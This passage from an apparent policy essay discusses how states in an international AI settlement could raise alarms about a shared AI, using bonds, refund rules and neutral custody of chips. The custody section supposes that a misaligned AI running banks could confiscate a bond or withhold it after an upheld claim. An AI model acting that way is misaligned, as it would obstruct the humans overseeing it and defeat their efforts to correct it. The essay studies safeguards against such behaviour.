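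Requiring several states to join an alarm might give each of them some cover, but if the states are following one another, five signatures might be little better evidence than one. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a similar problem, in which several potential victims can report the same abuser. When the punishment is large compared with what the abuser gains from the crime, each victim becomes more willing to report if the others do, and the reports can become almost uninformative. The comparison with a settlement is loose, because the abuser in the model decides whether to offend in light of the penalty, and a misaligned AI might not. One of the paper's remedies is a lighter punishment, and warnings might likewise be more informative if a successful one led to repair instead of permanent shutdown.

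Refunding the bond when a rejected claim was made in good faith would answer part of the objection. Suppose again that the judges are poor, upholding 30 per cent of sincere claims and 20 per cent of opportunistic ones, and that claimants can restart at once. No ordinary bond works under these conditions. But suppose the judges also refund the bond in 60 per cent of the sincere claims they reject and 20 per cent of the opportunistic ones. The sincere claimant then forfeits its bond 28 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.4) and the opportunist 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8). The sincere claimant would accept a bond of up to 179 and the opportunist one of up to 94, so any bond between these figures would deter the opportunist but not the sincere claimant.

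The improvement comes entirely from the judges' ability to recognise good faith. If they refunded the bond on 40 per cent of rejected claims of both kinds, the two limits would rise to 119 and 125, and again no bond would work. Motives are hard to judge, so tying refunds to conduct would be safer. A claimant might get its bond back if it had disclosed every test it ran, said beforehand which result would change its mind, and accepted a joint suspension. An opportunist could do all this too, but if the AI were sound, a complete record would show it passing most of its tests.

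The drafters could also charge only for remedies, not for warnings, using the ladder of responses described earlier. A safety institute could then submit a worrying result for free. Its government would pay a small charge if it asked for a pause, and would need to post a bond only if it wanted to restart its own system. Opportunists would send in some worthless warnings, but answering them would do far less harm than missing a real fault.

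### Custody of the bond

Somebody has to hold the bond, and under a settlement the shared AI might run the banks. A misaligned AI could confiscate the bond, or find reasons not to return it after the judges had upheld the claim. Suspending the AI during the inquiry might also stop the payment system. The rival can't hold the bond either, since it would gain from a rejection, and a bank in a neutral country might run on the same AI.

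The claimant could instead pledge part of its reserve of old chips. The parties would guard the chips together in a neutral country, in a building with no network connection, and destroy a share of them if the judges rejected the claim. An opportunist that won a race could easily replace lost money, but losing chips would make the race harder to start. If the judges wrongly rejected a sincere claim, the claimant would lose the same chips and be less able to protect itself from an AI that really was misaligned.

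A claimant can pledge its chips only if it waits for the ruling, because a state that restarts at once needs them and would have to pledge something else. No state can pledge more than it owns, and a government that expected to end up with nearly everything might risk all it had. A claimant that waited might still try to seize the stored chips before the ruling. The guards would need a way to disable the chips within minutes, and the host country would have to accept the risk of an attack.
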